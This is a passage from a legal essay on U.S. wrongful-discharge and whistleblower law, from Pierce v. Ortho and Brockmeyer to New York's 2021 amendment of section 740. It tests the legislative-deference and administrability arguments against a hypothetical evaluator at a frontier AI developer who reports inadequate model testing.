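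The democratic-deference rationale, a minor theme in *Geary*, became the main ground of decision in 2009. Mallissa Weaver worked for a small financial planning office and alleged that her employer had sexually harassed her until she resigned. Pennsylvania's Human Relations Act forbids sex discrimination only by employers with four or more employees, and hers had fewer. An intermediate court let her sue anyway, reasoning that the Act and the state constitution's guarantee of sexual equality expressed a clear policy regardless of the firm's size.

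Justice Baer (2009), writing for the majority in *Weaver v. Harpster*, reversed that ruling because the threshold reflected an "unambiguous policy determination by the legislature" that the smallest employers should not be liable. The vote was five to two, according to a blog's case note headed *employment* (2009), which also quotes the dissent. The dissent argued that the constitution itself made the policy against sex discrimination unmistakable, and that courts in several other states had allowed such claims against employers too small to be covered by those states' discrimination statutes.

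Deference to the legislature has a firmer basis in *Weaver* than in *Geary*. In *Weaver*, the legislature had written a rule about sex discrimination and chosen whom to exempt, so a court that allowed the claim would have overridden that choice. The *Geary* opinion shows no comparable choice about employees who warn of untested products.

Later judges have still treated the absence of a statute as nearly conclusive. Judge Stabile's non-binding decision in *Leiser, S. v. Chester Valley Golf Club* (2024) sets out the current test. An employer may not require an employee to commit a crime, prevent her from complying with a duty imposed by statute, or dismiss her when a statute specifically forbids it. Outside these situations, she can win only if the public policy she relies on is so obvious that there is "a virtual unanimity of opinion" about it, the phrase Stern used in *Mamlin*.

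Sabrina Leiser, who coordinated events at the golf club, alleged that she had seen security videos of a bartender drinking while he served, which Pennsylvania's Liquor Code forbids. When managers did nothing, she reported him to the state police bureau that enforces the Code. An officer called her supervisor on December 20, 2022, and about an hour later the supervisor fired her, citing a tip she had accepted in October. Leiser lost on a demurrer, as Geary had. No statute required her to report the bartender, and the Code did not forbid the club from firing her for doing so.

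Under California's section 1102.5, the same report would have been a protected disclosure. Pennsylvania's tort is therefore stricter than an ordinary legality requirement. The usual reasons for such a requirement do not explain the difference, because the legislature had already decided that the bartender's conduct was wrong and a judge could check the claim against a precise rule. Stabile instead deferred to the legislature on whether someone who reports a violation should have a remedy. He listed several subjects on which Pennsylvania's legislature forbids private employers to retaliate, including equal pay, discrimination and the safety of commercial vehicles. That list could mean that legislators deliberately left out everyone else, or equally that they dealt with problems one at a time and never reached this one. The *Petermann* court had not required California's perjury laws to include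 a ban on retaliation.

Stabile also cited *Geary* in a list of failed claims by employees who had no statutory duty to report. The list included claims by employees who had reported suspected Medicare fraud, the unlicensed transport of hazardous materials, and overbilling on a contract. Read this way, *Geary* means that an employee who volunteers a warning does so at her own risk, regardless of her expertise or whether she went over her superiors' heads. The state's general Whistleblower Law did not help Leiser because it does not cover private employees like her, although a state liquor board website said that it protected anyone who reported wrongdoing.

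Employees do win in Pennsylvania when a statute covers their own conduct. In 1989 the Superior Court, the state's intermediate appeals court, allowed a claim by an employee who alleged that Philadelphia Electric had fired him for reporting suspected violations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as a federal statute required. Later, a care worker who had refused mandatory overtime three times won more than $120,000 under a law against excessive overtime in health care, according to Marshall Dennehey's *The Pennsylvania Superior Court expands common law wrongful discharge to include retaliation*. Claims of being fired for refusing to commit a crime can also reach a jury, but they don't always succeed. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Superior Court upheld a judgment for Thomas Chevrolet against a technician who said the company had fired him for refusing to commit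 insurance fraud.

A statute that only declares safety in the public interest is not enough, as a helicopter pilot learned in 2024. Patrick DeVore, who had more than 35 years of experience, flew patients for Metro Aviation. In September 2017, nurses wanted to rearrange the cabin of a new, smaller helicopter to reach patients more easily in flight. DeVore called to ask whether this was safe and was put through to the head of maintenance, who said it was if the crew followed the flight manual. The next day a lead pilot accused him of ignoring the chain of command, and DeVore lost his temper with two colleagues. Metro suspended him and then fired him, saying he had failed to complete a pre-flight checklist.

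A jury awarded DeVore $2.5 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict because Pennsylvania's emergency medical services statute declares a public interest in a system that can adapt to patients' needs and reduce their "illnesses and injury risks". Olson and the rest of the panel vacated the award and ordered judgment for Metro, holding that DeVore had not identified a valid public policy exception. Olson wrote that Pennsylvania keeps such exceptions few to protect an employer's "inherent right to operate its business in the manner that it chooses".

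## Courts leave the definition of wrongdoing to legislatures, from 1980

In the two decades after *Geary*, courts in many other states accepted the public policy tort, and deference to the legislature became one of their main reasons for keeping it narrow.

### The democratic-deference argument

Set out in steps, the democratic-deference rationale runs as follows:

1. A court that awards damages to an employee dismissed over a warning has to decide that the conduct she warned about was wrong.
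2. Elected legislatures should decide which business conduct is wrong, because they answer to voters and can study a subject as a whole.
3. If no constitution, statute or rule made under a statute forbids the conduct, the legislature has not decided that it is wrong.
4. A court that awarded damages anyway would be taking the legislature's decision for itself.

On this argument, the employee should lose unless she can point to a law. Few people dispute that legislatures should settle contested questions about acceptable risk. It is easier to challenge the assumption that a court cannot protect a warning without condemning the conduct, and the inference that the employer should win because the legislature has not addressed the matter.

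### Maryland, Wisconsin and California

Gerald Adler was an assistant general manager in American Standard's commercial printing division, responsible for finding ways to run it better. He alleged that he had discovered commercial bribes, falsified sales figures and officers who spent company money on themselves. Staff at headquarters praised his candor and assured him his job was safe. He planned to raise the problems at a meeting in October 1978, but his two superiors told him to resign, and when he refused they dismissed him for "unsatisfactory performance".

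In *Adler v. American Standard Corp* (1981), Adler argued before the Supreme Court of Maryland that bribery and false records were so plainly against public policy that he did not need to name a statute. The judges accepted the tort and agreed that they had never looked for public policy only in statutes, regulations and earlier judgments. But they called unwritten public policy "a very nebulous concept" and said that declaring it was "normally the function of the legislative branch". They ruled against Adler, who had given few details of the conduct he alleged and whose lawyer could not say whether it was a crime.

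The complaint was so vague that the case is weak evidence of how the court would have treated a well-documented danger. A later Maryland case is better evidence. Debra Parks marketed prescription drugs for Alpharma until 2006. According to Whiteford's *Maryland Court of Appeals Clarifies Scope of Wrongful Discharge Tort*, she said the company dismissed her for complaining internally that it had not told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that one of its drugs could kill patients who drank alcohol. Ali reports that the court ruled against her in 2011 because the federal statutes she relied on were "too vague".

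Wisconsin's judges were stricter about sources of public policy from the start. In May 1980, Dun & Bradstreet dismissed Charles Brockmeyer, who managed its credit services in the state. He argued, among other things, that the company feared how he might testify about his former secretary's sex discrimination claim. The judges accepted that one could infer this fear from the record. But they found no evidence that the company had asked him to lie, and no clear policy against dismissing someone whose testimony might hurt his employer.

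In *Brockmeyer v. Dun & Bradstreet* (1983), the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that public policy "must be evidenced by a constitutional or statutory provision". It added that an employee could not sue merely because her conduct was praiseworthy or had benefited the public, which is often all that someone who warns of a lawful danger can claim.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that even this limited claim would usurp the legislature's power. Steinmetz replied that judges would only be advancing policies the legislature had already declared, and that the at-will rule was common law, which judges could adapt. Justice Day agreed that Brockmeyer should lose but would not have recognized the claim at all. New York's highest court had taken the same position in *Murphy v. American Home Products* earlier that year.

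Kentucky's Supreme Court soon adopted Steinmetz's rule. The Wisconsin State Law Library's *Employment Relations* (2025) still lists *Brockmeyer* among the cases behind the state's jury instruction on wrongful discharge. In *Hausman v. St. Croix Care Center* (1997), the Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to create a broad exception for whistleblowers, but it protected nursing home staff who had obeyed a legal duty to act against the abuse or neglect of residents.

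California's Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992), holding that courts may not declare public policy without a basis in a constitution or statute. It relaxed this rule slightly in *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), where an inspector had objected to his employer's shipping defective aircraft parts. The court accepted federal aviation safety regulations as a source of public policy because an agency had written them to carry out a statute. This still defers to the legislature, which can choose to act through an agency. But the change helps only employees in fields where an agency has already written rules.

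### Pierce v. Ortho: a physician objects to a trial drug

Grace Pierce, a physician, directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. Her duties included setting the procedures for testing whether new drugs were safe and effective. In spring 1975, she was the only medical doctor on a team developing liquid loperamide, a treatment for diarrhea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The concentration was the same as in the version sold in Europe, but 44 times what the FDA allowed in a soft drink.

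At first, the whole team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop. But by late March everyone except Pierce had decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently because of a directive from the marketing division. The intermediate appeals court, in its opinion in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation*, said the team had given in to pressure from management.

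The company's next major step was to ask the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce objected in a memorandum in April. On May 9 she told her supervisor, Samuel Pasquale, that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath, in which physicians promise to do no harm. He removed her from the project and asked her to choose other projects. She said that in June he told her she had not acted as a director and that senior staff considered her unpromotable. She resigned the next day and sued. The judges assumed in her favor that the loperamide dispute was the only reason she lost her job.

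In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), Justice Pollock of the Supreme Court of New Jersey recognized the public policy tort and accepted more sources of public policy than Wisconsin later would: legislation, administrative rules and decisions, judicial decisions and, in some instances, a profession's code of ethics. Pierce therefore did not need to show that Ortho had broken a statute, but six of the seven justices still ruled against her without a trial.

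They saw a difference of opinion largely because of what Pierce and her lawyer had said. Asked under oath whether she had thought the drug unsafe, Pierce answered "I didn't know" and called saccharin controversial. She accepted that Pasquale was entitled to his view. Her lawyer told the court that Pierce would not ask a jury to decide whether saccharin was safe or call experts on its dangers. Pierce argued instead that, given the controversy, continuing with a formula Ortho might soon be able to replace was an unnecessary risk. The Supreme Court of New Jersey therefore had two physicians who disagreed about what risk was acceptable, and no evidence that either was wrong.

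Pollock found the Hippocratic oath too general to settle the matter. He gave more weight to the FDA's role, since the agency had to approve any test on humans and had not yet received an application. He reasoned that Pierce could not have harmed anyone by continuing her work, and that the case would be "far different" if Ortho had insisted on human tests after the agency refused. The case is a strong example of the democratic-deference rationale because Congress had given an agency the power to decide whether Ortho could test the drug on people, and Pollock did not want courts to decide such debatable questions first.

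He also warned of "chaos" if a single doctor could decide by conscience whether a project should continue. Justice Pashman, the only dissenter, replied that Pierce had claimed no such power and wanted only to keep her job while expressing her view and declining to take part. Ortho had been able to continue the project by reassigning staff. He added that the FDA might never have learned that a safer formula was possible, so the approval process depended on professionals inside companies who could speak freely. He would also have let Pierce rely on codes of research ethics such as the Declaration of Helsinki, which tells doctors to stop experiments on people if the hazards outweigh the benefits. She had not cited specific codes, but when she filed her complaint no one knew that the court would require her to.

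Pashman was right that Pierce did not claim a veto over the drug's testing, since a company that pays damages to a doctor it dismissed can still test its drug. But the Supreme Court of New Jersey had a stronger argument about the evidence. Even under a danger standard with a reasonable-belief test, Pierce would have struggled because she testified that she did not know whether the drug was unsafe. She would have had to argue that giving children a substance of disputed safety was a serious danger in itself.

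New Jersey's legislature later passed a whistleblower statute that built on *Pierce*. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation*, an employee whose case involved a clearer hazard than the one in *Pierce* won under that statute. The court found that selling gasoline in Japan that contained five percent or more benzene was incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy.

### How far Pierce resembles a dispute over AI risk

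Like Pierce, the evaluator at the frontier developer has the job of judging whether a product is safe. Experts disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, and she can say only that the company has not tested this model enough to know whether it is dangerous. A court that followed Pollock could easily call this a difference of technical opinion. She would also have less to cite than Pierce, since AI evaluators have no licensing board and no code of ethics as well established as medicine's.

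However, the FDA had to consider Ortho's drug before any patient could receive it, whereas a frontier developer can release a model for immediate public use without comparable approval. A court hearing the evaluator's case could not assume, as Pollock could, that an agency would examine the risk before anyone was exposed to it. Pashman's point about information is also stronger here, because an agency that does not review a model before release is less likely to find out that the developer cut its testing short.

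The evaluator also reported her concern without refusing to work. She left the decision to her managers, so Pollock's fear that one employee would decide whether a project continues hardly applies.

A defender of the legality requirement could answer that the lack of a regulator strengthens the case for judicial restraint, because without an agency's standard to apply, a judge would have to decide how much testing was enough. This objection applies only if a court has to decide this to protect the report.

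### Courts that read public policy more broadly

International Harvester dismissed an employee named Palmateer for telling the police that a coworker might have committed a crime. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled, by four votes to three, that he could sue. The majority admitted that no statute required citizens to help investigate crime, but held that public policy favored those who did. The Supreme Court of Maryland noted in *Adler* that the dissenters could find this policy only in a "vague belief" and not in anything the legislature had expressed.

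*Palmateer* departed less from legislation than this exchange suggests, because Illinois had already made the reported conduct a crime. The judges added only a remedy for the person who reported it, which Pennsylvania's courts later refused to give Leiser. In *Wheeler v. Caterpillar Tractor Co.* (1985), the Supreme Court of Illinois extended the rule to a radiographer who had refused to work with a radioactive cobalt unit, and held that he did not need to have complained to a regulator. The court spoke broadly of protecting citizens' lives, but he too could rely on legislation, since he alleged violations of federal nuclear safety regulations.

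Washington's Supreme Court went further in two decisions that Ali describes. In *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996), an armored-truck driver left his vehicle outside a bank and helped tackle a man who was holding a knife to a woman's throat. Loomis fired him for breaking its strict rule against leaving the truck, adopted partly because robbers try to lure drivers out. No statute covered the situation, but the court inferred a public policy of protecting human life by drawing on other areas of law, including the right to use deadly force in self-defense and the power of the police to act without a warrant when a life is in danger.

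In *Danny v. Laidlaw Transit Services* (2008), a company dismissed an employee a few months after she took time off to move with her five children to a domestic violence shelter. The court found a clear public policy against domestic violence in several sources, including a statute that required the police to make arrests. It also relied on *Gardner*, although nobody's life was in immediate danger. By contrast, Ali points to a 1995 ruling by a federal judge in Pennsylvania against a woman whose employer dismissed her after her former husband attacked her.

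These decisions show that judges can identify a public policy from several laws even when none of them covers the case. But neither Gardner nor Danny was a whistleblower, and no one disputed that the danger, a knife in Gardner's case and domestic violence in Danny's, was real and unacceptable. The decisions are therefore of limited help in a case like Pierce's, where informed people disagree about the risk.

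West Virginia uses the same loose test as Washington, but *Jarrell v. Frontier West Virginia* (2023) shows how narrowly a court can apply it. Todd Jarrell, a cable technician, discovered that coworkers were sabotaging the company's communication lines, a crime under state statute, to earn overtime for repairing them. By Ali's account, a supervisor told him that the coworkers were "untouchable", so he went to upper management, and Frontier dismissed him within a year. Jarrell alleged that someone had died because the lines were down during a medical emergency.

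The court still ruled for Frontier. It said the statute created a mere "property crime" and did not express a substantial public policy, and it worried that employers would not know such a law limited their power to dismiss. Deference to the legislature is a poor justification for this result, because legislators had already decided that the conduct was wrong. The statute punishes anyone who damages equipment and so causes "a disruption of communications services", which harms the public as well as the company. The concern about notice is an administrability argument, and it is not a strong one where an employee has reported a crime.

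Michigan has a compromise: a safety statute can supply the public policy even if nobody has broken it. Cleveland Stegall, who worked on computer systems at a car plant, told supervisors in April 2016 that he suspected there was asbestos in the building. He repeatedly asked for air test results and lost his job in June. The lower courts found no evidence that the companies had broken the law. The Michigan Supreme Court majority in *Stegall v. Resource Technology Corporation* (2024) let his claim continue on the basis of state and federal workplace safety laws. Justice Zahra dissented, arguing that Stegall did not fit any of the narrow exceptions to the at-will rule and that the majority had given too little attention to the closure of the plant where he worked.

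The majority did not decide whether the company had fired Stegall over the asbestos. Its approach leaves more to the legislature than a general appeal to human life does, because legislators have at least chosen the subject by passing a safety statute. The approach would not help an employee whose concern falls outside any such statute.

### Whether protecting a report prohibits the conduct

If a court protected the evaluator, her company could still release the model without more tests, and no regulator could fine it for skipping them. The court would have decided only that the company could not dismiss her for saying that the testing was inadequate. Under a reasonable-belief test, the court would not have to decide whether she was right. Congress already protects civil servants who report a serious danger arising from a lawful policy, and that protection does not make the policy unlawful.

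Defenders of the requirement can reply that liability still burdens lawful conduct. In New Jersey, the tort can bring punitive damages as well as compensation. A company fearing such a suit might run tests it considered pointless, or keep an evaluator whose judgment it distrusted. A jury that thought the release reckless might also punish the company for it by increasing the evaluator's award. Lawsuits that make an activity more expensive partly undo a legislature's deliberate choice to allow it.

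The company can avoid most of this burden by continuing the activity and not retaliating. Its size also depends on what the employee does. An internal warning may take only an hour of a manager's time, but a report to a regulator may start an investigation, and if an employee refuses an assignment, the company must find someone else to do it. The democratic objection is therefore stronger against a right to refuse lawful work, which Pierce wanted, than against a right to warn a manager. It still applies to warnings, because a judge who protects them has decided that they justify some burden on employers.

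The democratic-deference argument is about which decisions judges should leave to legislators, so it gives legislators little reason to vote against a danger standard. At most, they might worry that the standard would leave juries to decide which dangers are serious.

### Who made the at-will rule and who can change it

Judges made the at-will rule, as *Payne* already shows, and that weakens the case for leaving changes to legislatures. Steinmetz noted in *Brockmeyer* that, according to commentators, an 1877 treatise by Horace Wood had influenced many courts, and that the cases Wood cited did not support the rule.

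The best answer is that legislatures have chosen to change only parts of the rule. The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed seven grounds on which state law already forbade dismissal, including jury service and military service. One could infer that legislators meant to leave the rest of the rule alone, and the Supreme Court of Texas reasoned similarly about whistleblowers in *Austin v. HealthTrust* (1998). Steinmetz concluded instead that no legislature could cover every wrongful dismissal. As with Stabile's list in *Leiser*, the exceptions alone are not enough to decide between these views.

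Legislatures can also reverse the courts. In Ali's example, the Arizona Supreme Court ruled against an employer, and the state legislature responded by passing the Employment Protection Act of 1996, which wrote the at-will presumption into statute.

But a legislature can also pass a statute when it thinks a court has protected employees too little, so the power to reverse does not by itself favor either side. Employers may be better organized to get a bill passed, because those who lose a case know that the ruling affects them, while most people who might one day be dismissed for a warning do not know it yet. If so, legislators are more likely to correct a mistaken ruling in favor of employees than one against them. Employees do have some organized allies, such as the association of trial lawyers that filed a brief in *Brockmeyer*, where the state's manufacturers also filed one. Arizona is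 only one example, so it shows that reversal is possible but not how often it happens.

### Ali's proposal to protect all internal safety reports

Ali wants courts to use the tort to protect every reasonable internal report about public health or safety. An employee would have to show that she reported such a concern to a supervisor, that it was connected to the employer's business, and that the report caused her dismissal. She would not have to name a statute that anyone had violated. The employer could still win by offering an overriding justification.

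The proposal adapts the looser test used in Washington, Ohio and West Virginia by presuming that two of its elements are met. Ali argues that every state has a clear policy of protecting human life, citing *Gardner*, state health statutes and federal agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. He also argues that firing people for internal warnings would always jeopardize that policy, because others would then keep quiet.

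The agreement he describes is only very general. Nearly everyone wants to protect life, but that does not settle how much saccharin a court should allow in a children's medicine or how many tests it should require before a company releases a model. Stern's "virtual unanimity" test in *Mamlin* would exclude both questions.

Ali's better argument is that he asks little of the employer. An internal report does not bring in government investigators or cause a public scandal, and the manager remains free to reject it. A court therefore needs to find agreement only that managers should hear about possible dangers, which is much easier to find than agreement on the right level of risk.

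An Ohio case suggests that courts can handle such claims. Barbara Blackburn, a dental assistant, and Heather Esposito, a hygienist, told their employer that a dentist often came to work hungover and had seriously injured a patient. Their claim under Ohio's whistleblower statute failed because the court did not think they had reported a crime, but their public policy tort claim survived summary judgment. The facts were unusually clear, however, and a court would find it harder to assess a disagreement between specialists.

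Ali would also protect less serious concerns than New York's danger standard does, because employees who had to judge severity themselves might say nothing. This makes sense for a nurse who notices a problem during a busy shift, but at a company whose main product raises constant safety questions, the same rule could cover a large share of ordinary technical disagreements.

Employers would then rely heavily on the overriding justification, which Ali does not define in detail. U.S. Steel could have said that Geary disrupted its chain of command, and the evaluator's company could say it had lost confidence in her judgment. Courts would have to decide whether such reasons were good enough, so much of the old dispute about managers' freedom would continue.

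Another problem for the evaluator is that Ali's test covers only internal reports. It would protect her for telling her manager but not for telling a public authority after he did nothing. If the company convinced the jury that it dismissed her for reporting outside the company, she would lose. Coward, who had spoken only to her supervisor, would be in a much better position. The proposal therefore helps employees least when their managers ignore them, which is when a regulator most needs the information that Pashman had in mind.

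Ali turns to the courts partly because he expects most legislatures to refuse broader protection. This argument is awkward to put to a judge who worries about legislating from the bench. A court that adopts a danger standard overrides the state's legislators only if they have already considered and rejected one. Ali's main evidence is general hostility to labor laws, which does not show whether legislators in a particular state have done so.

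## Statutes adopt an objective legal test, and some later relax it

New York's courts never adopted the public policy tort. They left the subject to the legislature, which passed a narrow whistleblower statute in 1984 and broadened it in 2021. Because New York has tried both a strict legality requirement and a danger standard, it is a good place to test the administrability rationale.

### New York's first whistleblower statute

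American Home Products dismissed Joseph Murphy, an assistant treasurer, in 1980. He alleged that this was punishment for telling senior managers about at least $50 million in illegal accounting manipulations. In *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused to let him sue for wrongful discharge. It reasoned that legislators could hear from the employers and employees affected by a new rule, and could set different standards for different kinds of work. The court has kept to this position. In 2018, a lower appellate court wrote that the Court of Appeals had "repeatedly refused to recognize exceptions to, or pathways around," the at-will rule (decision reproduced in New York Appellate Digest).

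The year after *Murphy*, the legislature enacted section 740 of the Labor Law, which protected an employee who reported a violation of a law, rule or regulation only if the violation also created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee who reported a lawful danger, or a crime that endangered nobody, had no claim. In 2017, for example, an appellate court dismissed the claim of an employee who had complained about violations of federal customs law, because the violations did not affect public health. A New York trial court cites that case in *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (2025).

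Employees who did qualify had only one year to sue, could not have a jury, and could recover lost pay but not punitive damages, according to Proskauer's *New York’s Whistleblower Protection Law Is Dramatically Expanded* (2021), a blog post by a law firm that defends employers.

### Bordell: a reasonable mistake about radiation

Frank Bordell worked for General Electric at Knolls Atomic Power as a health physicist, a specialist in radiation safety. He told his superiors that as many as seven employees might have received enough radiation to require a report to the federal Department of Energy. Their response did not satisfy him, so he went to the department himself. General Electric suspended him three weeks later and fired him eight days after that.

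Bordell conceded that the company had not broken any law, but argued that section 740 protected a reasonable belief that it had. In *Bordell v. Gen. Elec. Co* (1996), the New York Court of Appeals ruled against him because the statute's wording covered only actual violations. The judges also contrasted section 740 with the state's whistleblower statute for public employees, which the legislature had amended in 1986 to protect reasonable beliefs without making a similar change to section 740.

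This is better evidence of a legislative choice than the lists of exceptions that judges relied on in other states, because New York's legislators had considered the same question for a different group of workers. But they may not have turned to private employees yet. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740*, the legislative history of the 2021 amendment treats the difference as a discrepancy to correct.

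The actual-violation rule placed the whole risk of being wrong on the employee. Bordell had to decide whether to speak before anyone had established how much radiation his colleagues had received. The rule also made an employee prove a violation even though the employer held most of the records.

A hotel worker's case shows the effect of this burden. He said he had told managers that windows stood wide open without safety bars, that flammable materials blocked a fire exit, and that the hotel had no permits for its construction work. The hotel later dismissed him. Pospis Law's *First Department Reverses Dismissal of NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim* (2024) quotes an appellate ruling that his claim would have failed under the old statute because he had not proved an actual violation. The court applied the amended statute instead and revived his claim.

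### The 2021 amendment

Several bills to expand section 740 failed before the pandemic gave the idea new support. In July 2020 the State Senate passed a bill by Senator Jessica Ramos. She said in the New York State Senate's *Senator Jessica Ramos Passes Bill Expanding Whistleblower Protections to Workers* (2020) that essential workers were losing their jobs for revealing that employers provided too little protective equipment, failed to take proper safety measures or violated labor laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a later bill in October 2021, and it took effect on January 26, 2022.

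*An Act to amend the labor law* (2021) changed the definition of a protected disclosure in two ways. It protected an employee's reasonable belief, and it let that belief concern either a violation or a danger, where the old statute had required both. It also lifted the old limits on juries and punitive damages and gave employees two years to sue.

The amendment also protects disclosures whether or not they are part of the employee's job. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that some courts had denied protection under other whistleblower laws to employees whose disclosures were part of their job, a rule that could exclude compliance officers and internal auditors. It could also have excluded the evaluator at the frontier developer.

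The legislature said little about lawful danger when it gave its reasons for the amendment. In *Cueto*, Goetz found two main purposes in the bill jacket, the official file on the bill. One was to protect employees who report illegal conduct that does not endanger the public, "from sexual harassment to tax evasion". The other was to end the requirement of an actual violation. Neither purpose required protecting reports of danger where no one suspects a violation. That protection may have arisen partly because the drafters joined the two old conditions with "or", although Ramos had listed poor safety measures separately from violations of law. The amendment is therefore weak evidence that New York's legislators examined the reasons for a legality requirement and rejected them.

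Law firms that advise employers objected mainly to the cost and uncertainty. Proskauer warned of "significant additional liability". Davis Wright Tremaine told employers to prepare for a possible surge of complaints and pointed out that the statute does not define "reasonably believes".

No published count of section 740 filings since January 2022 shows whether a surge followed. A rise would be hard to attribute to the amendment, because Ogletree Deakins, another firm that represents employers, reported that whistleblower and workplace safety cases had already been increasing since March 2020. In June 2025 Goetz wrote that no New York state court had yet analyzed the amended wording, though several federal trial courts had. The lack of state court analysis suggests that the new standard had not overwhelmed the state's judges, but published opinions are a poor measure of how many people sue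 or settle.

### What a legal test should make easier

The administrability rationale makes four claims for the legality requirement:

- **Notice:** employers can find out in advance which reports they may not punish.
- **Proof:** the parties have something definite to prove.
- **Consistency:** different judges reach the same result in similar cases.
- **Early dismissal:** courts can end weak suits before either side pays for a trial.

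The requirement comes in two forms. The actual-violation rule in *Bordell* is the more objective because it ignores what the employee believed. Most modern statutes, including California's, protect a reasonable belief in a violation, so a court must examine what the employee knew and how she interpreted it. A danger standard requires much the same inquiry into an employee's belief about a danger.

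### Notice, and whether employees can find the right law

The West Virginia court ruled against Jarrell, the cable technician, partly because employers need notice of what the law forbids. Ali quotes its statement that employers should not face liability under a standard "too general to provide any specific guidance". The concern is reasonable, because a manager who wants to dismiss a poor worker needs some idea of whether the worker's past complaints will lead to a lawsuit, and "substantial and specific danger" is vaguer than a speed limit or a staffing ratio.

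But a legality requirement does not give the manager one clear rule. California's statute covers violations of any federal, state or local law, and New York's definition has included executive orders and court decisions since 2021. Pospis Law's *Court of Appeals Broadly Interprets New York’s General Whistleblower Statute* (2014) describes a ruling that an employee did not need to name a law when she complained or when she sued, although the old statute still required her to prove an actual violation. An employer could therefore dismiss someone without knowing which law would later decide the case.

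In *Azhar v BlackRock Inc* (2026), the judge, Goetz, largely inferred for himself which laws the employee had in mind. Hamdan Azhar, who worked at the investment company BlackRock, discovered that a supervisor had not disclosed that her husband was a managing director at a firm to which BlackRock had awarded a contract. He says he told another supervisor that this was an illegal conflict of interest. BlackRock argued that he had mentioned only its own "core principles", which are not law. Goetz let this part of the claim proceed because he thought it reasonable to assume, given BlackRock's role as a financial institution, that Azhar believed the secrecy broke financial laws on self-dealing.

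The requirement is harder on employees, who have to tell laws apart from other rules that look similar. In *Cueto*, an employee complained in January 2024 that her manager was coughing in a shared office without a mask. Neither company health practices nor public health guidelines counted as law. The governor's emergency orders would have counted, but they had expired in June 2021.

An employee who finds a relevant rule may still lose if a judge considers the rule too vague. Ali cites a Missouri case in which a regulation was too vague to establish public policy. Ali also cites a Vermont case in which professional guidelines did not protect an employee who had reported a doctor's violent remark about a mentally ill patient.

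Bordell, Coward and the evaluator all had technical training in the dangers they reported, and none of them was a lawyer. A legality requirement makes their protection depend on law, the subject they know less about. Under a danger standard, protection depends on whether they had good grounds for a judgment that their work had taught them to make.

### Ease of proof: Owens v. Delta

A dispute over airline uniforms shows what the parties have to prove under a danger standard. Regal Summer Owens, a Delta flight attendant, developed rashes, blisters and fevers while wearing the purple uniform introduced in 2018. Delta later let her wear an alternative made without some potential allergens. In 2022 it began requiring everyone to wear either the purple uniform or a new grey one, which she said affected her even more. She told her manager about her symptoms in March. Delta suspended her in May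 and dismissed her in June, citing her attendance.

Owens sued under section 740 and several disability laws. In *Owens v. Delta Airlines, Inc* (January 2025), Judge Block of the federal court for the Eastern District of New York sent the section 740 claim to trial, holding that a jury could find Owens's belief in a danger reasonable. He did not ask whether the uniforms broke any law, and he did not have to decide whether they were dangerous. A federal health institute had acknowledged skin problems from the purple uniform, and the flight attendants' union had found at least six pieces of the grey one dangerous to health. Delta relied on a textile safety certificate.

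This was simpler than a trial over whether the uniforms were safe, which would have needed chemists and doctors. It was probably also simpler than a case under the old section 740, which would have required Owens to prove both a violation and a danger.

Most of the opinion concerns why Delta dismissed her. The airline had a long record of her absences. She answered that the uniforms might have caused some of them, and that Delta had kept a colleague with more attendance problems. A legality requirement would not have made this dispute easier to resolve. It also would not have helped in a 2026 case, reported by Bloomberg Law, in which an executive alleged that Chartwell Pharmaceuticals had fired him for reporting unsafe drug manufacturing. The judge let the claim proceed because the executive had adequately alleged a link between his reports and the dismissal, in part by alleging that someone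 had told him to "mind his own business".

### Consistent results

Critics of danger standards can point to *Owens* and *Cueto*, which two judges decided within five months of each other under the same statutory wording. Delta argued that Owens had complained only about her own health. Judge Block replied that other attendants wore the same uniforms, and that passengers might be at risk if attendants in pain reacted slowly. Judge Goetz, however, rejected Cueto's claim that a sick manager endangered the office and the wider public, calling the danger "too speculative".

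The evidence explains part of the difference. Owens could point to findings about the uniforms and reports of similar reactions among her colleagues, whereas Cueto had seen one person cough. Goetz also distinguished a case in which an appellate court had allowed a claim about an unmasked visitor early in the pandemic, before vaccines were available. But the judges also seem to have disagreed about who counts as the public. Block cited a court's statement that claims had been allowed where only one person might have been harmed, while Goetz cited a decision that limited the phrase to the public at large. Block's point about distracted attendants was also fairly speculative.

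This disagreement predates the 2021 amendment. The old section 740 also used the phrase "substantial and specific danger," so New York judges had been interpreting it since the 1980s. They had held, for example, that a danger must rest on more than speculation. The amendment let employees rely on the phrase without also proving a violation.

Legal tests have produced inconsistent results too. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal to protect employees of public companies who report suspected securities violations and several kinds of fraud. Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* that administrative judges refused to protect employees who had reported general fraud rather than fraud connected with securities, and that they demanded extraordinary specificity about the illegal conduct. Modesitt (2013) reports in *Why Whistleblowers Lose* that the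 Labor Department's review board then reversed several of its own restrictive decisions after the Obama administration appointed five new members. The outcome therefore depended on who sat on the board, even though Congress had given it a list of laws to apply.

### Early dismissal and the outcome studies

A legality requirement has its clearest advantage at the start of a lawsuit, when a judge can dismiss a complaint because it alleges no violation. Under a reasonableness test, the judge will often have to wait for evidence. In *Azhar*, Goetz told BlackRock that it could argue later that its employee's belief was unreasonable. That delay costs the company money even if it eventually wins.

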